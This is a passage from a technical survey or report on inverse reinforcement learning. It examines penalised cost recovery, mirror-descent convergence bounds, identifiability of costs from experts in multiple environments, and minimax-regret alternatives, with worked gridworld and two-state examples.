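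The apprentice's policy matched the optimal one except at the five highest stock levels, where it ordered one or two units. Junca and Leiva take this as evidence that the method can recover a near-optimal policy, but the method's inputs do not imply that policy. Raising the restocking level to S units is profitable when the chance of selling the last unit, multiplied by the difference between the selling price and the discounted ordering cost, exceeds the holding cost plus a tenth of the ordering cost. By this rule, the best level is 12 under both the prior and the recovered parameters, and 7 under the cost the expert acts on. Under the true cost it is 14 or 15, depending on how the model cuts off very high demand. An exact apprentice trades off the prior cost against distance from the expert, and neither is a reason to choose 14. The solver's approximation error may therefore explain part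 of the match.

Junca and Leiva then varied the prior, with an optimal expert and α still at 0.1. They made each prior by shifting every true parameter by a random amount. The maximum shift rose from 0% to 100% in 100 steps, and they averaged five draws at each step. The learned cost moved further from the truth as the prior got worse. The selling price, the largest parameter, had priority in the fit. Some error remained even with a perfect prior, which they attribute to the approximate algorithm. They did not compare the learned cost with the prior itself, so the results don't show how much the demonstrations helped. In theory an exact solution could not be worse than the prior here, because the expert is optimal.

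The sweep over α used the suboptimal expert again, with the true cost as the prior, and raised α from 0 to 0.5. As α rose, the learned cost approached the true cost. This was guaranteed, because a larger α pulls the solution towards the prior, which here was the true cost. The experiment therefore confirms that the penalty works as designed, but it cannot show which α to use when the prior is wrong. The expert's gap also widened with α, as the objective implies.

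The apprentice had a lower true cost than the expert at every α tested. At α = 0, however, an exact apprentice would copy the expert because the class contains every cost between −1 and 1, so any advantage at that end of the range must come from the solver.

### The gridworld with half the map known

The second task is a gridworld in which obstacles have a cost of 1, goals −1 and all other cells 0. Wind sometimes changes the agent's move, and the discount factor is 0.7. Junca and Leiva created a suboptimal expert by stopping a linear programming solver early. The prior contained the correct costs for a random half of the obstacles and a random half of the goals, and zero everywhere else. Each run had 100,000 iterations.

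Without a penalty (α = 0), the learned cost was nonzero across much of the map. As α rose, the cost in more cells approached zero and the main obstacles stood out more. When α was too large, the learned cost began to miss obstacles that were absent from the prior and that the demonstrations gave little information about. Small penalties of α = 0.001 and 0.005 brought the cost map closer to the truth, while the apprentice's policy still closely resembled the one learned at α = 0.

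A less informed prior would probably produce much of this improvement. Most cells in the true map cost zero, so a prior of zero everywhere would be right about them, and pulling the learned cost towards it would clear the same cells. Comparing this prior with the half-known map would help show how much of the improvement comes from knowing particular obstacles and goals, and how much comes from favouring costs that are mostly zero.

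### Choosing the weight in practice

There is no established rule for choosing α, and Junca and Leiva describe finding one as an open challenge. Experiments with related methods suggest that the best value depends on the problem. *A Fenchel-Young Loss Approach to Data-Driven Inverse Optimization* (2025) varies the regularisation weight in a different method for recovering objectives from decisions. In one example, the error in the recovered parameters first falls and then rises as the weight grows. In another, the best weight changes with the sample size. The paper attributes the poor results at high weights to bias. The best weight could be identified in these experiments because the true parameters were known, but an analyst applying the method to real behaviour does not know them.

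Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues recommend choosing the weight that performs best on new data, for example by cross-validation, which fits the cost on part of the record and scores it on the rest. This works when the score measures what the analyst wants. If the score is the expert's gap, cross-validation tends to select small weights even when the expert makes mistakes. In the 70–30 example, with plenty of data, the gap on new observations is 0 for α up to 0.5, 0.09 at α = 1 and 0.18 under the prior. Cross-validation would therefore select the tie, although the prior might be right. New data from the same environment also cannot test the shaping term inherited from the prior.

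Qu, He and colleagues (2023), in *Model Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Structural Risk Minimization*, offer a principled rule for a related choice, which class of reward functions to use. A simple class may not contain the true reward, while a complex one may overfit. For each class, their method adds a penalty for complexity to a measure of how badly the class fits the demonstrations, then picks the class with the lowest total. The method does not set the weight on a prior cost within a given class.

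An analyst who knows roughly how good the expert is can set a limit g on the gap instead of choosing α. Among the costs under which the expert's gap is at most g, the analyst then chooses the one nearest the prior. For any g between the smallest possible gap and the gap under the prior, some α gives the same cost. In the 70–30 example, a limit of 0.09 corresponds to α = 1. If the prior is correct, the right limit is 0.18, and the method returns the prior. The limit is easier to interpret than α because it is in the same units as the cost, but the analyst still has to get it from a source other than the demonstrations.

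## Algorithms and their convergence

The obvious way to find a saddle point is for each player to take small steps along its own gradient, but these steps can lead away from the saddle point even when it is unique.

### Gradient steps in a small game

Let one player choose x to minimise xy and the other choose y to maximise it. The only saddle point is (0, 0). With a step size of 0.1, simultaneous gradient steps give

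x′ = x − 0.1y and y′ = y + 0.1x.

Squaring and adding gives x′² + y′² = 1.01(x² + y²), so every step multiplies the distance from the solution by √1.01 ≈ 1.005. The players slowly spiral outwards around the solution. If they start at (1, 0), they are 1.64 away from it after 100 steps.

Adding a penalty of 0.25x² to the first player's objective changes that player's update to x′ = 0.95x − 0.1y, and the eigenvalues of the combined update then have size √0.96 ≈ 0.98. In the long run, the distance from (0, 0) shrinks by about 2% per step, and after 100 steps from (1, 0) it is 0.12. Single steps can still increase the distance. At x = 0 the penalty has no slope, so the next step multiplies the distance by 1.005, as it did without the penalty. But the circling turns errors in y into errors in x, which the penalty reduces, so a penalty on one player's choice can make both players converge.

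In this game, a penalty αx² can make the steps converge only if the step size is below 2α. With a penalty of 0.025x² and the same step size, the long-run factor is about 1.0025, so the players spiral outwards again.

### Averaging the iterates

Without a penalty, the usual remedy is to return the average of all points visited. Each step changes y by the step size times x, so the sum of the x values is the total change in y divided by the step size. The average of x is therefore small as long as y has not moved far. After 10,000 steps of size 0.01 from (1, 0), the last point is 1.65 from the solution, but the average is less than 0.01 from it.

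Averaging fails if the spiral grows too quickly. After 1,000 steps of size 0.1, the last point is about 145 away from the equilibrium, and even the average is more than 1 away. The steps must be small enough for the length of the run, or the players must choose from bounded sets.

On bounded sets, the standard measure of progress is the duality gap, the sum of what the two players could gain by switching to their best replies. If x and y lie between −1 and 1, the gap in this game is |x| + |y|. In the proof that Junca and Leiva adapt for their algorithm, the expected gap of the average is at most the sum of two terms. The first accounts for the distance to the solution and is proportional to 1/(ηT), where η is the step size and T the number of steps. The second is proportional to η and to the mean square of the sampled gradients. Choosing η to balance the two terms gives a bound that falls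 as 1/√T. The proof requires convexity for one player and concavity for the other, but no curvature.

Averaging the iterates stops the circling but does not remove the ambiguity in the cost. When a game has many saddle points, a small duality gap shows only that the average is nearly a saddle point, not which one.

### Stochastic mirror descent

Junca and Leiva use averaging together with a cost penalty. Their algorithm needs the prior cost ĉ, the penalty weight α, and a source of state-action pairs drawn from the expert's occupancy measure. It also needs a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action, but not the transition probabilities themselves. It keeps a current cost c, a function v of the state and a distribution μ over state-action pairs. Each iteration has four steps:

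1. Draw one pair from the expert, one from μ and one uniformly at random, and simulate a next state for the first two.
2. Lower the cost of the expert's pair by η and raise the cost of the pair from μ by η. Move the cost of the uniformly drawn pair towards its prior value by a fraction 2αη|S||A| of the distance.
3. Adjust v at the sampled states, so that it penalises μ for violating the flow constraint.
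4. Draw another pair uniformly and simulate its next state. Estimate its reduced cost from the values of c and v before this iteration's updates, multiply its share in μ by exp(−η|S||A| × reduced cost), and rescale the shares to sum to one.

The algorithm clips the costs to the range from −1 to 1 and clips (1−γ)v to the same range. It returns the averages of c, v and μ. The averaged μ may not satisfy the flow constraint exactly, but it still yields a policy in the usual way.

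In the inventory experiment, with 136 state-action pairs, α = 0.1 and η = 0.01, the second step moves one cost 27% of the way to its prior value. It corrects each cost about once every 136 iterations.

The method is called mirror descent because it measures step length differently for different sets. It updates costs by addition, as in ordinary gradient descent, and probabilities by multiplication, which keeps them positive. Measuring steps this way makes the distance term for μ in the bound grow only logarithmically with the number of state-action pairs.

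### Why the bound worsens with the penalty

Junca and Leiva prove that the expected duality gap is at most ε after a number of iterations of order

max{ α²|S|³|A|²/ε², |S||A| log(|S||A|)/ε² }.

A stronger penalty increases the first term, although curvature helped in the xy game. The α² comes from noise in the estimate of the penalty's gradient. This gradient is 2α(c − ĉ), and the algorithm estimates it from one randomly chosen entry multiplied by |S||A|. The estimate is correct on average, but its mean square is 4α²|S||A|‖c − ĉ‖², which can be as large as 16α²|S|²|A|². The number of iterations in the bound is proportional to this mean square.

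The published powers of |S| and |A| are incorrect because the lemma on gradient noise omits a factor of |S||A|. Restoring this factor makes the first term α²|S|³|A|³/ε² and does not change the dependence on α and ε.

The proof uses only the size of the penalty's gradient, not the penalty's curvature, so it would give the same bound for a linear term with equally large sampled gradients. Much of the noise is also avoidable, because the analyst knows c, ĉ and α and can compute the penalty's gradient exactly with |S||A| operations per iteration and no extra simulation.

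The bound looks different if the aim is an accurate cost. Strong convexity implies that

α‖c − c\*‖² ≤ duality gap,

where c\* is the unique penalised solution. To get within a distance r of c\*, the analyst needs a gap of αr². Substituting this for ε cancels α² from the first term and turns the second into |S||A| log(|S||A|)/(α²r⁴). For a given accuracy in the cost, then, the guarantee does not worsen as the penalty gets stronger, and it can improve.

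The guarantee has little bearing on the published experiments. For the inventory problem and a gap of 0.1, the formulas in the proof require about 1.6 billion iterations for the policy side alone, but Junca and Leiva ran 10,000. The proof also requires the exponent in the fourth step to stay below ½ in absolute value. With η = 0.01 it can reach 27, so a single sample can change a probability by many orders of magnitude.

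### What the measurements show

One of Junca and Leiva's two measures of convergence in the gridworld was the sum of absolute changes from one iteration to the next. By this measure, the cost settled faster at α = 0.1 than at smaller weights, while v and μ settled at similar rates for every α. A small change does not show that the solution is near, because adding one more point to an average of t points changes it by an amount of order 1/t, whether or not the average is approaching the solution.

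The second measure, the duality gap, was computed every 25 iterations on a smaller 6-by-6 grid with a separate optimisation solver. The gap closed more slowly under stronger penalties, as the bound predicts, possibly because the sampled gradients were noisier. With 144 state-action pairs, the noise formula gives a maximum of about 3,300 for the mean square of the sampled penalty gradient at α = 0.1, but only about 8 at α = 0.005. Junca and Leiva's bound for the sampled gradient of v is about 33 on this grid, so the penalty can be the main source of noise at α = 0.1 but not at α = 0.005.

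The gaps at different weights are not directly comparable, because the penalty is part of the objective. A gap of 0.1 guarantees that the cost is within 1 of c\* when α = 0.1, but only within 10 when α = 0.001. An algorithm can therefore locate the cost sooner with a larger weight, even if its gap closes more slowly.

### Adversarial imitation

The problem so far is convex in the cost and concave in the occupancy measure. Adversarial imitation methods instead adjust the parameters of a policy. Expected reward is generally not concave in those parameters, so gradient steps might stop at a policy that is only locally optimal. Guan, Xu and Liang (2020), in *When Will Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning Algorithms Attain Global Convergence*, proved that several common methods still reach the global optimum if the objective is strongly concave in the reward parameters w for every policy.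 They note that practitioners often add a strongly convex penalty ψ(w), which makes the objective strongly concave in w when the reward is linear in w.

Guan and colleagues' algorithms take many gradient steps on the reward for every step on the policy. The penalty's curvature makes the reward error shrink exponentially in this inner loop, so about log(1/ε) steps are enough to reach error ε. As with the earlier best-reply formula, the curvature also makes the best reward change gradually with the policy, so the policy's objective is smooth. For policies with a separate probability for each action in each state, they show that every stationary point of this objective is a global optimum.

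The number of samples needed to reach an accuracy of ε depends on how the policy is updated. Projected gradient steps need about 1/ε⁴ samples, while trust-region steps, which limit how much the policy changes at once, need about 1/ε³. Adding an entropy penalty on the policy reduces this to 1/ε², so the best rate comes from penalizing both the cost and the policy.

The penalty introduces an error of its own. Under any reward in the class, the expert outperforms the learned policy by at most

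max ψ(w) + ε.

If ψ is nonnegative and the learner copied the expert, the penalised objective would be at most zero for every w. The optimal value is therefore at most zero, and the learned policy's value is at most ε. Removing the penalty can add at most the penalty's largest value. With ψ(w) = (λ/2)‖w‖² and weights of length at most one, the extra error is at most λ/2. A smaller λ tightens this bound but also reduces the curvature, and the proof for projected gradient steps then requires smaller steps.

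The theorem's guarantee covers the policy, not the reward. With linear rewards, a penalty centred at zero and no policy penalty, an algorithm can converge as guaranteed and still return the zero reward.

### Recentring the penalty

A penalty with a fixed centre changes the solution. Proximal-point methods avoid this by moving the centre to the current iterate at every step, so the penalty disappears once the iterates stop moving. In effect, each player uses the gradient at the point where the step will end. In the xy game this gives x′ = x − 0.1y′ and y′ = y + 0.1x′, which divides the distance from the solution by 1.005 at each step, whereas using the gradient at the current point would multiply it by 1.005.

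Viano and colleagues apply this idea to imitation by penalising changes in the occupancy measure from one iteration to the next. Each iteration then maximises one smooth concave function over the cost weights and the long-run values of actions together, and then makes a simple update to the policy. This avoids alternating between cost and policy updates, which can be unstable.

If every maximisation is exact, the policy's error falls as 1/K, where K is the number of iterations. With sampled gradients, the guarantee for a target error ε requires about 1/ε⁵ simulated transitions and 1/ε² expert trajectories. It assumes that the transition probabilities are linear in known features.

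The moving penalty does not act on the cost, so it does not select a particular cost. If the features can express a shaping term, adding that term to the cost leaves the function that Viano and colleagues maximise unchanged, apart from sampling error. They recover a cost explicitly. When they swapped the effects of the actions in one gridworld, this cost still produced an optimal policy, while the copied policy failed. They do not expect such transfer in general, because their method does not address shaping.

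An analyst could recentre the cost penalty in the same way. In the earlier one-state example with an optimal expert and α = 2.5, a penalty centred at the prior (0.5, −0.1) gives the cost (0.3, 0.1), under which the expert still has a gap of 0.2. Recentring the penalty at that cost and solving again gives (0.2, 0.2), which is inverse-feasible. Repeated recentring removes the expert's gap for any α, provided the class contains an inverse-feasible cost. But the final cost may not be the one nearest the prior, and the method would treat all of an expert's mistakes as preferences.

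### Reward guarantees from a policy penalty

An algorithm can also have a guarantee for its reward when only the policy is penalized. Renard, Schlaginhaufen and colleagues (2024), in *Convergence of a model-free entropy-regularized inverse reinforcement learning algorithm*, put an entropy penalty on the policy and none on the reward, which is a weighted sum of features with bounded weights. Each iteration takes one policy improvement step and one gradient step on the weights, both based on simulated trajectories. With the entropy penalty, each policy step removes a fixed fraction of the policy's shortfall from the optimum for the current reward. If the reward changes slowly enough, the policy stays close to optimal as it changes, so the algorithm need not solve a full planning problem for each reward.

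Renard and colleagues prove that, if the reward class contains a reward that makes the expert optimal, about 1/ε² simulated samples are enough to find a reward under which the expert is within ε of optimal. With about 1/ε⁴ samples, the optimal policy for the recovered reward is within ε of the expert's policy in total variation at every state. The policy guarantee needs more samples because the expert's gap from optimal is proportional to a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is at least twice the square of the total variation distance. Guaranteeing a policy error of at most ε therefore requires a gap of order ε².

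The first guarantee concerns only the expert's gap, so any weights that make the expert optimal satisfy it.

The theorem also has no term for the number of demonstrations. The proof treats sampling error in the expert's feature totals as if it averaged out, but the algorithm fits the reward to those same totals, so the error and the fitted reward are correlated. With a fixed number of demonstrations, more simulation cannot remove this error.

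### How many demonstrations are needed

In 2026, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour bounded the error from a limited number of demonstrations. They assume an exact minimiser of the entropy-penalised gap, linear rewards and a fixed number of periods. Let ŵ be the weights fitted to n expert trajectories, w\* the weights that unlimited data would give, and H the Hessian at w\*, which measures how well behaviour determines each direction. If H is positive definite and n is large enough, then with high probability

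(ŵ − w\*)ᵀH(ŵ − w\*) is of order d\*/n,

up to a logarithmic factor and a smaller term. The effective dimension d\* combines the variability of the expert's feature totals with the inverse of H. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the expert's trajectories also approaches its lowest achievable value at the rate 1/n. Earlier bounds on the excess loss were of order 1/√n, so reducing it tenfold took a hundred times as much data instead of ten times.

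The faster rate comes from the curvature of the loss. A finite sample changes the loss only by a linear term, whose slope is of order 1/√n. Near w\* the loss is approximately quadratic, so this slope moves the minimiser by order 1/√n. The excess loss scales with the square of that movement, so it is of order 1/n.

In the one-state problem with τ = 1 and an expert who takes the first action 80% of the time, the true cost difference is 1.386 and the curvature is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. After n choices, the standard error of the estimated difference is about 1/√(0.16n), which is 0.25 for n = 100. If the true difference were 5, the same number of choices would give a standard error of about 1.2, at least by this large-sample formula.

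Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that when the transitions are deterministic and the class contains the expert's reward, no estimator can improve on a squared error of order τk/n, where k is the number of features. This lower bound matches their upper bound up to logarithmic factors. With random transitions, d\* can be larger than τk. Maximum likelihood might do better in that case, but its objective is not convex in general, and they leave open whether any method can be both statistically optimal and practical to compute.

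If some directions are flat, the analysis applies only to the others, so it gives no rate for learning a shaping term. With a penalty on the cost, the earlier error bound of 1/(2α√n) covers every direction, but it bounds only the distance from the penalised solution.

### Where the convexity fails

Uniqueness and most of these guarantees require the gap to be convex in whatever the penalty acts on. When a neural network represents the reward, a strongly convex penalty on its parameters does not ensure this. Suppose a network multiplies two weights, so that the reward is w₁w₂φ for a feature φ. Changing the sign of both weights changes neither the reward nor the penalty (λ/2)(w₁² + w₂²), so doing this to any nonzero solution gives another solution. The smallest penalty that gives a coefficient k = w₁w₂ is λ|k|, so the penalty on the reward resembles the L1 rule and is no longer strongly convex.

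Guan and colleagues require the objective to be strongly concave in the parameters. A large enough penalty can make it so, but the penalty has to outweigh the curvature of the network over the whole parameter set. Their bound on the policy error grows with the largest value of the penalty, so a penalty this large may make the bound too loose to be useful.

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Overparameterization*, use very wide two-layer networks, which are almost linear in their parameters near a random starting point. Their single-loop algorithm updates the estimated action values once per reward update, with separate step sizes so that the policy adapts faster than the reward. They report that it finds a reward within ε of the global optimum in about 1/ε⁸ steps, or 100 million for ε = 0.1, ignoring constants. The objective is a likelihood,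 which shaping terms do not affect, so even a globally optimal reward is not unique unless the network excludes the alternatives.

Convexity can also disappear when an algorithm uses different variables. Written with rewards and occupancy measures, the *SPRINQL* game, whose penalty pulls the reward towards the reference r̄, is concave for the reward player and convex for the policy player. For efficiency, Hoang and colleagues replace the reward by a Q-function, using

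r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γE[Vπ(s′)],

where Vπ is the policy's expected Q-value plus its entropy. The policy now appears inside the squared penalty. They prove that the objective is still concave in Q but no longer convex in the policy, so it may not have a unique saddle point. The usual formula for the best policy given Q can also fail.

The penalty term is not convex in the policy, as a small example shows. Suppose the next state has two actions, both with Q = 0, so that Vπ is the entropy of the choice between them. This entropy is 0 for either deterministic policy and about 0.69 for an even mixture. If Q(s,a) − r̄(s,a) = 0.5γ, the penalty term contributes −0.25αγ² to the objective under each deterministic policy and about −0.04αγ² under the mixture, whereas a convex function cannot be higher at the midpoint than at both ends.

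Hoang and colleagues restore the missing properties by optimising a lower bound on the objective, derived for nonnegative Q. They expand the square and drop the part of the cross term that causes the difficulty. The bound is exact if Q is at most r̄ everywhere, but Q includes future rewards and will often be larger. When the reward equals r̄ and the expected next value V is positive, the original penalty is zero but the new one is 2α(γV)². The modified problem is easier to solve, but it no longer favours the reward closest to r̄.

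## Whether the unique cost is the right one

A strongly convex penalty produces a unique cost whatever the evidence is, so uniqueness alone is no reason to believe the cost. The cost is unique because the optimisation problem has only one solution, but the analyst chose part of that problem, including the penalty and the prior cost ĉ. Even an algorithm that reaches the exact minimiser may therefore return a cost that the evidence does not identify. The evidence identifies a cost if no other cost in the allowed class is compatible with it, apart from those that differ only in ways that never affect behaviour, such as by an added constant.

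### Two unique answers from one record

Suppose two analysts observe the same expert in the two-state example, who moves from state 1 and stays in state 2. The first analyst's prior is the true cost, (1, 1, 0, 0), where the entries are the costs of staying in 1, moving from 1, staying in 2 and moving from 2. The second analyst's prior is the same cost with its shaping term removed, (0.5, 0, 0, 0.5), so the expert is optimal under both. Each analyst's penalty and gap are therefore zero at their own prior, which makes that prior the unique minimiser for every penalty weight α.

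Now let the two actions in state 1 swap effects, as before. Staying in state 2 has zero cost under both cost functions, so we only need to work out what an agent does in state 1.

| | Total cost of going to state 2 | Total cost of remaining in state 1 | Optimal choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First cost, old transitions | 1 | 2 | go |
| Second cost, old transitions | 0 | 1 | go |
| First cost, new transitions | 1 | 2 | go |
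| Second cost, new transitions | 0.5 | 0 | remain |

Under the true cost, the second analyst's agent incurs a cost of 2 from state 1 when it could have incurred a cost of 1. The analyst could not have detected this problem from more demonstrations in the old environment.

### What a second environment adds

Watching an expert after the swap does separate the two costs. Suppose the expert has an entropy penalty with τ = 1. In the old environment, its action probabilities gave two equations:

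2c(1,stay) − c(1,move) − c(2,stay) = 1 and 2c(2,move) + c(1,move) − 3c(2,stay) = 1.

An expert with the same cost in the new environment gives the same two equations with c(1,stay) and c(1,move) exchanged. Subtracting the exchanged version of the first equation from the original gives c(1,stay) = c(1,move). The remaining equations then make both costs in state 2 lower by 1 than those in state 1, so the cost is determined up to an additive constant.

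This works because each environment determines the cost only up to shaping terms, which depend on its transitions. A change to the cost leaves the expert's policy the same in both environments only if it is a shaping term in both. Cao and colleagues call a pair of environments value-distinguishing if constants are the only such changes. They prove that two entropy-penalised experts who share a cost, one in each environment of such a pair, determine it up to a constant.

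The environments may also differ only in their discount factors. A less patient expert gives less weight to the next state, which helps to separate immediate costs from future ones. Cao and colleagues tested this on a random problem with 10 states and five actions. They first fitted a reward to the exact policy for γ = 0.95, starting from six random points. The fitted rewards reproduced that policy almost perfectly, but they were wrong. When they added the exact policy for γ = 0.25, they recovered the reward up to a constant each time, with errors about ten times smaller.

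One expert with a deadline can be enough if the cost stays the same over time and the analyst knows the cost of ending in each state. In the last period, the expert's choices reveal the differences between immediate costs. Earlier choices also reveal how much the expert cares about where it goes next. A theorem of Cao and colleagues shows that two periods are enough in the two-state example if the expert starts in state 1.

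An analyst can keep the penalty and still use the extra evidence by adding the gaps from the two environments. If the bounds on the cost class have no effect, the stationarity condition becomes

2α(c\* − ĉ) = (μ₀ − μ_E,₀) + (μ₁ − μ_E,₁),

where the subscripts 0 and 1 mark the environments. The first bracket is perpendicular to the shaping terms of the old environment and the second to those of the new one. Their sum only has to be perpendicular to the shaping terms that the environments share, so the data can now correct the rest of the prior.

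The earlier prior, (0, 0, 1, 1), wrongly makes state 2 the costly one. With this prior and the old environment alone, the selected cost approaches (0.6, −0.2, 0.4, 1.2) as α goes to zero. This limiting cost reproduces the expert's old behaviour exactly, but it predicts a 24% chance of going from state 1 to state 2 after the swap, when the true chance is 62%. With both environments, the selected cost approaches the true one, (1, 1, 0, 0). Its level is also right, but only because the prior happens to have the correct average.

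A second environment can also show that the model of the expert is wrong. With only one environment, any policy that gives every action positive probability fits some cost, so it cannot contradict the entropy model. In the two-state example, two policies provide four independent numbers, but a cost has only three once we ignore an additive constant. The policies must therefore satisfy one relation, and if they don't, no shared cost explains them both. A penalty on the cost would still give a unique answer, although the analyst might notice the problem from the remaining gap in the fit.

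### How different the environments must be

*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland et al., 2022) turns the condition into a rank test. The shaping terms of each environment form a matrix with |S| columns. Placing the two matrices side by side gives a combined matrix, and the experts identify the cost up to a constant exactly when its rank is 2|S| − 1, one less than its number of columns. In experiments with 18 states and five actions, all 100 random pairs of environments had the required rank of 35.

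Realistic problems often fail the test because they include exogenous variables, which are parts of the state that the agent cannot influence, such as the weather. A cost that depends only on the weather adds the same total to every policy, so observing more experts cannot reveal it. Rolland and colleagues give the example of a firm that chooses its investment while its productivity changes at random. The model has 400 states, and two experts facing different amounts of randomness give a rank of 552, but the test requires 799.

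An analyst can predict behaviour in a new environment without identifying the true cost, as long as every cost that fits the observed experts leads to the same policy there. Rolland and colleagues also give a rank condition for this. The firm model satisfies it for a third environment in which productivity shocks have a standard deviation of 0.6, compared with 0.02 and 0.04 for the observed experts. In a gridworld with random wind, four experts were enough to predict behaviour under any distribution of winds, although the reward remained ambiguous.

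Restricting the cost to known features can also remove the ambiguity. In the firm model, the true reward is a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and investment. The behavior of two experts then identifies even the reward's level, because no combination of these features is constant. This result depends on choosing the right features.

A rank condition either holds or fails, so it cannot show when two environments differ only barely enough to satisfy it. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, gives an example with two states, A and B, and γ = 0.9. The true reward is 1 per step in B and 0 in A. In one environment, actions have no effect on the next state. In the other, a single action in A changes the transition probabilities by a small amount β. The rank condition holds for every positive β,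 yet both experts are nearly optimal under the true reward with its sign reversed, because their actions have little or no effect on the next state.

The mistake becomes expensive in a third environment, where an agent in A can remain there or go to B, and B is permanent. The agent with the reversed reward remains in A about 96% of the time at each step. Its average loss is 4.81 in total discounted reward, all of it from runs that start in A. (The paper's formula for the third environment names the wrong state, but this version reproduces the reported loss.)

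Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the rank with principal angles, which measure how far apart two sets of shaping terms point. The smallest angle is always zero because all environments share the constants. The next one, θ₂, is positive exactly when the rank condition holds. If each expert is within ε̂ of optimal under the recovered reward, the loss in any new environment is at most

ε̂ / [ησ sin²(θ₂/2)],

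where η and σ measure the curvature of the policy penalty and of its dual.

In the report's two-state example, fully swapping the actions' effects in state 1 gives θ₂ ≈ 37° and sin²(θ₂/2) = 0.1. If the effects swap only 10% of the time, the pair still passes the rank test, but θ₂ falls to 3.5° and the bound is about 100 times looser.

The constants in the bound are also large. For the full swap, with costs between 0 and 1, τ = 1 and equal starting probabilities, the paper's formula for entropy multiplies ε̂ by about 4.5 million. To guarantee a loss below 0.1, the experts' gaps would have to be below about 0.00000002. The bound is a worst-case guarantee, so actual losses may be much smaller.

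With only one expert, the bound has a second term that grows with the largest angle between the old and new environments. More data cannot reduce this term, so the guarantee is useful only for small changes in the environment.

The paper's experiments used a 6-by-6 gridworld with two experts, one facing a north wind and the other an east wind. The wind strength ranged from 0.01 to 1, and each expert provided between 1,000 and 1,000,000 trajectories of 100 steps. Stronger winds made the two environments more different and increased the angle θ₂. The recovered rewards were then closer to the true reward and worked better in two new environments, one with a south wind and one with no wind but rotated actions. When θ₂ was small, the recovered reward depended heavily on its random starting point. The method needed many demonstrations even in this small gridworld.

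### Keeping every cost that fits

If no second environment is available, an analyst can report the whole inverse-feasible set instead of one cost. The formula c = Bv + λ describes the set compactly, and estimating the set requires only the expert's policy and the transitions.

Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli studied how much data such an estimate needs. In their 2023 paper they proved that, for H periods, an accuracy of ε and a failure probability of δ, the number of samples must be at least of order

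H³|S||A|(|S| + log(1/δ))/ε².

Sampling every state-action pair equally often achieves this rate up to logarithmic factors. The second factor of |S| appears because the set contains a cost for every function v, so the estimated transitions must be accurate for all of these functions at once. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli later avoided estimating the whole set. They score any proposed reward by the expert's gap and accept it if the gap is small enough.

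Even with a set of costs instead of a single one, we still have to choose a policy. Zhou and Li (2023), in *PAGAR*, choose the policy with the smallest worst-case regret over the set. A policy's regret under a reward is how far its return falls below that of the best policy for that reward. Their method searches the set for the reward under which the current policy has the most regret, then improves the policy under that reward.

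A task that illustrates the method requires visiting each of two states with probability at least ½ within five steps. A policy succeeds only if it takes one particular action at the start with probability between 0.5 and about 0.70. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning selects a reward for visiting just one of the states. The optimal policy for that reward always takes that action and visits the other state less than a quarter of the time. The minimax policy succeeds if the set of rewards also includes enough that fit the demonstrations less well.

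The idea also applies to the two analysts' costs after the swap. Suppose an agent starts in state 1 and goes to state 2 with probability p at each step. Its regret is (1−p)/(1+p) under the first cost and p/(1+p) under the second.

| Policy in state 1 | Regret, first cost | Regret, second cost | Worst case | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always remain | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Go with probability ½ | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
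| Always go | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Going half the time has the smallest worst-case regret. Multiplying the second cost by 10 leaves it equally consistent with the expert but lowers the best probability of going to 1/11. The inverse-feasible set contains every positive multiple of its members, so worst-case regret has no upper limit until the analyst bounds the costs. These bounds affect the policy much as a prior would.

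The minimax approach also requires a policy that does reasonably well under every reward in the set. Zhou and Li note that no such policy exists if the set contains an informative reward and its negative. In the original environment with exact data, the expert's policy meets this requirement because it has zero regret under every inverse-feasible cost. Copying the expert is therefore a minimax solution, and keeping the set is useful mainly when the environment changes or the data are incomplete.

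Zhou and Li tested transfer with ten demonstrations from a maze with one wall. Without further demonstrations, they then trained policies in mazes with more walls and in a maze with four rooms. Their method outperformed three imitation methods, including *IQ-Learn*. These results show that the policies were useful, but they do not show that the set contained the demonstrators' true reward.

A Bayesian analysis keeps the set and assigns a weight to each cost in it. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) introduced this approach. Data from one environment do not change the prior distribution of the shaping term, as in the earlier Gaussian case, but the analyst can carry that uncertainty into predictions for a new environment.

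### The case for a single cost

A planner often needs a single cost, and there is a good argument for giving it one even when the analyst is uncertain. For a fixed policy, expected cost is linear in c, so the average of ⟨μ,c⟩ over a posterior distribution is ⟨μ,c̄⟩, where c̄ is the average cost. An agent that wants the lowest expected cost can therefore plan with c̄. If the two analysts' costs are equally likely, their average is (0.75, 0.5, 0, 0.25). After the swap, going to state 2 costs 0.75 under this average and remaining in state 1 costs 1, so the agent goes to state 2, which is also the choice with the lowest average regret in the table.

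The penalised solution corresponds to the most probable cost, which equals the posterior mean only for some posteriors, such as a Gaussian. Even the mean omits information that matters to an agent that can ask questions, run an experiment or avoid choices with a small chance of disaster.

Another advantage of a stated prior is that other people can inspect it. In Junca and Leiva's inventory problem, a reader can see that the prior sets the ordering cost at 4 and can rerun the method with another value. The cost that an unpenalised solver returns depends instead on details such as the starting point, which are harder to judge.

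With the data and α fixed, changing the prior moves the selected cost by at most the same distance, which is a standard property of adding a squared distance to a convex function. Two people whose priors are 0.1 apart will therefore obtain costs at most 0.1 apart. Their predictions can still differ if two actions are nearly tied, so it is best to compare the predictions directly, for example by running the method with several plausible priors and reporting which predictions hold under all of them.

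### Aims and irrationality

Every identification result so far assumes that the analyst knows how the expert turns a cost into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They describe an agent as a reward combined with a planner, which is any rule for turning a reward into behaviour. The observer must infer both from behaviour alone.

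Many pairs then fit. All four in the next table, written in terms of costs, explain the deterministic expert in the two-state example.

| Planner | Cost | Sum of squares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minimises the cost | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 |
| Maximises the cost | (−1, −1, 0, 0) | 2 |
| Minimises the cost | (1, 0, 0, 1), a charge for every action the expert avoids | 2 |
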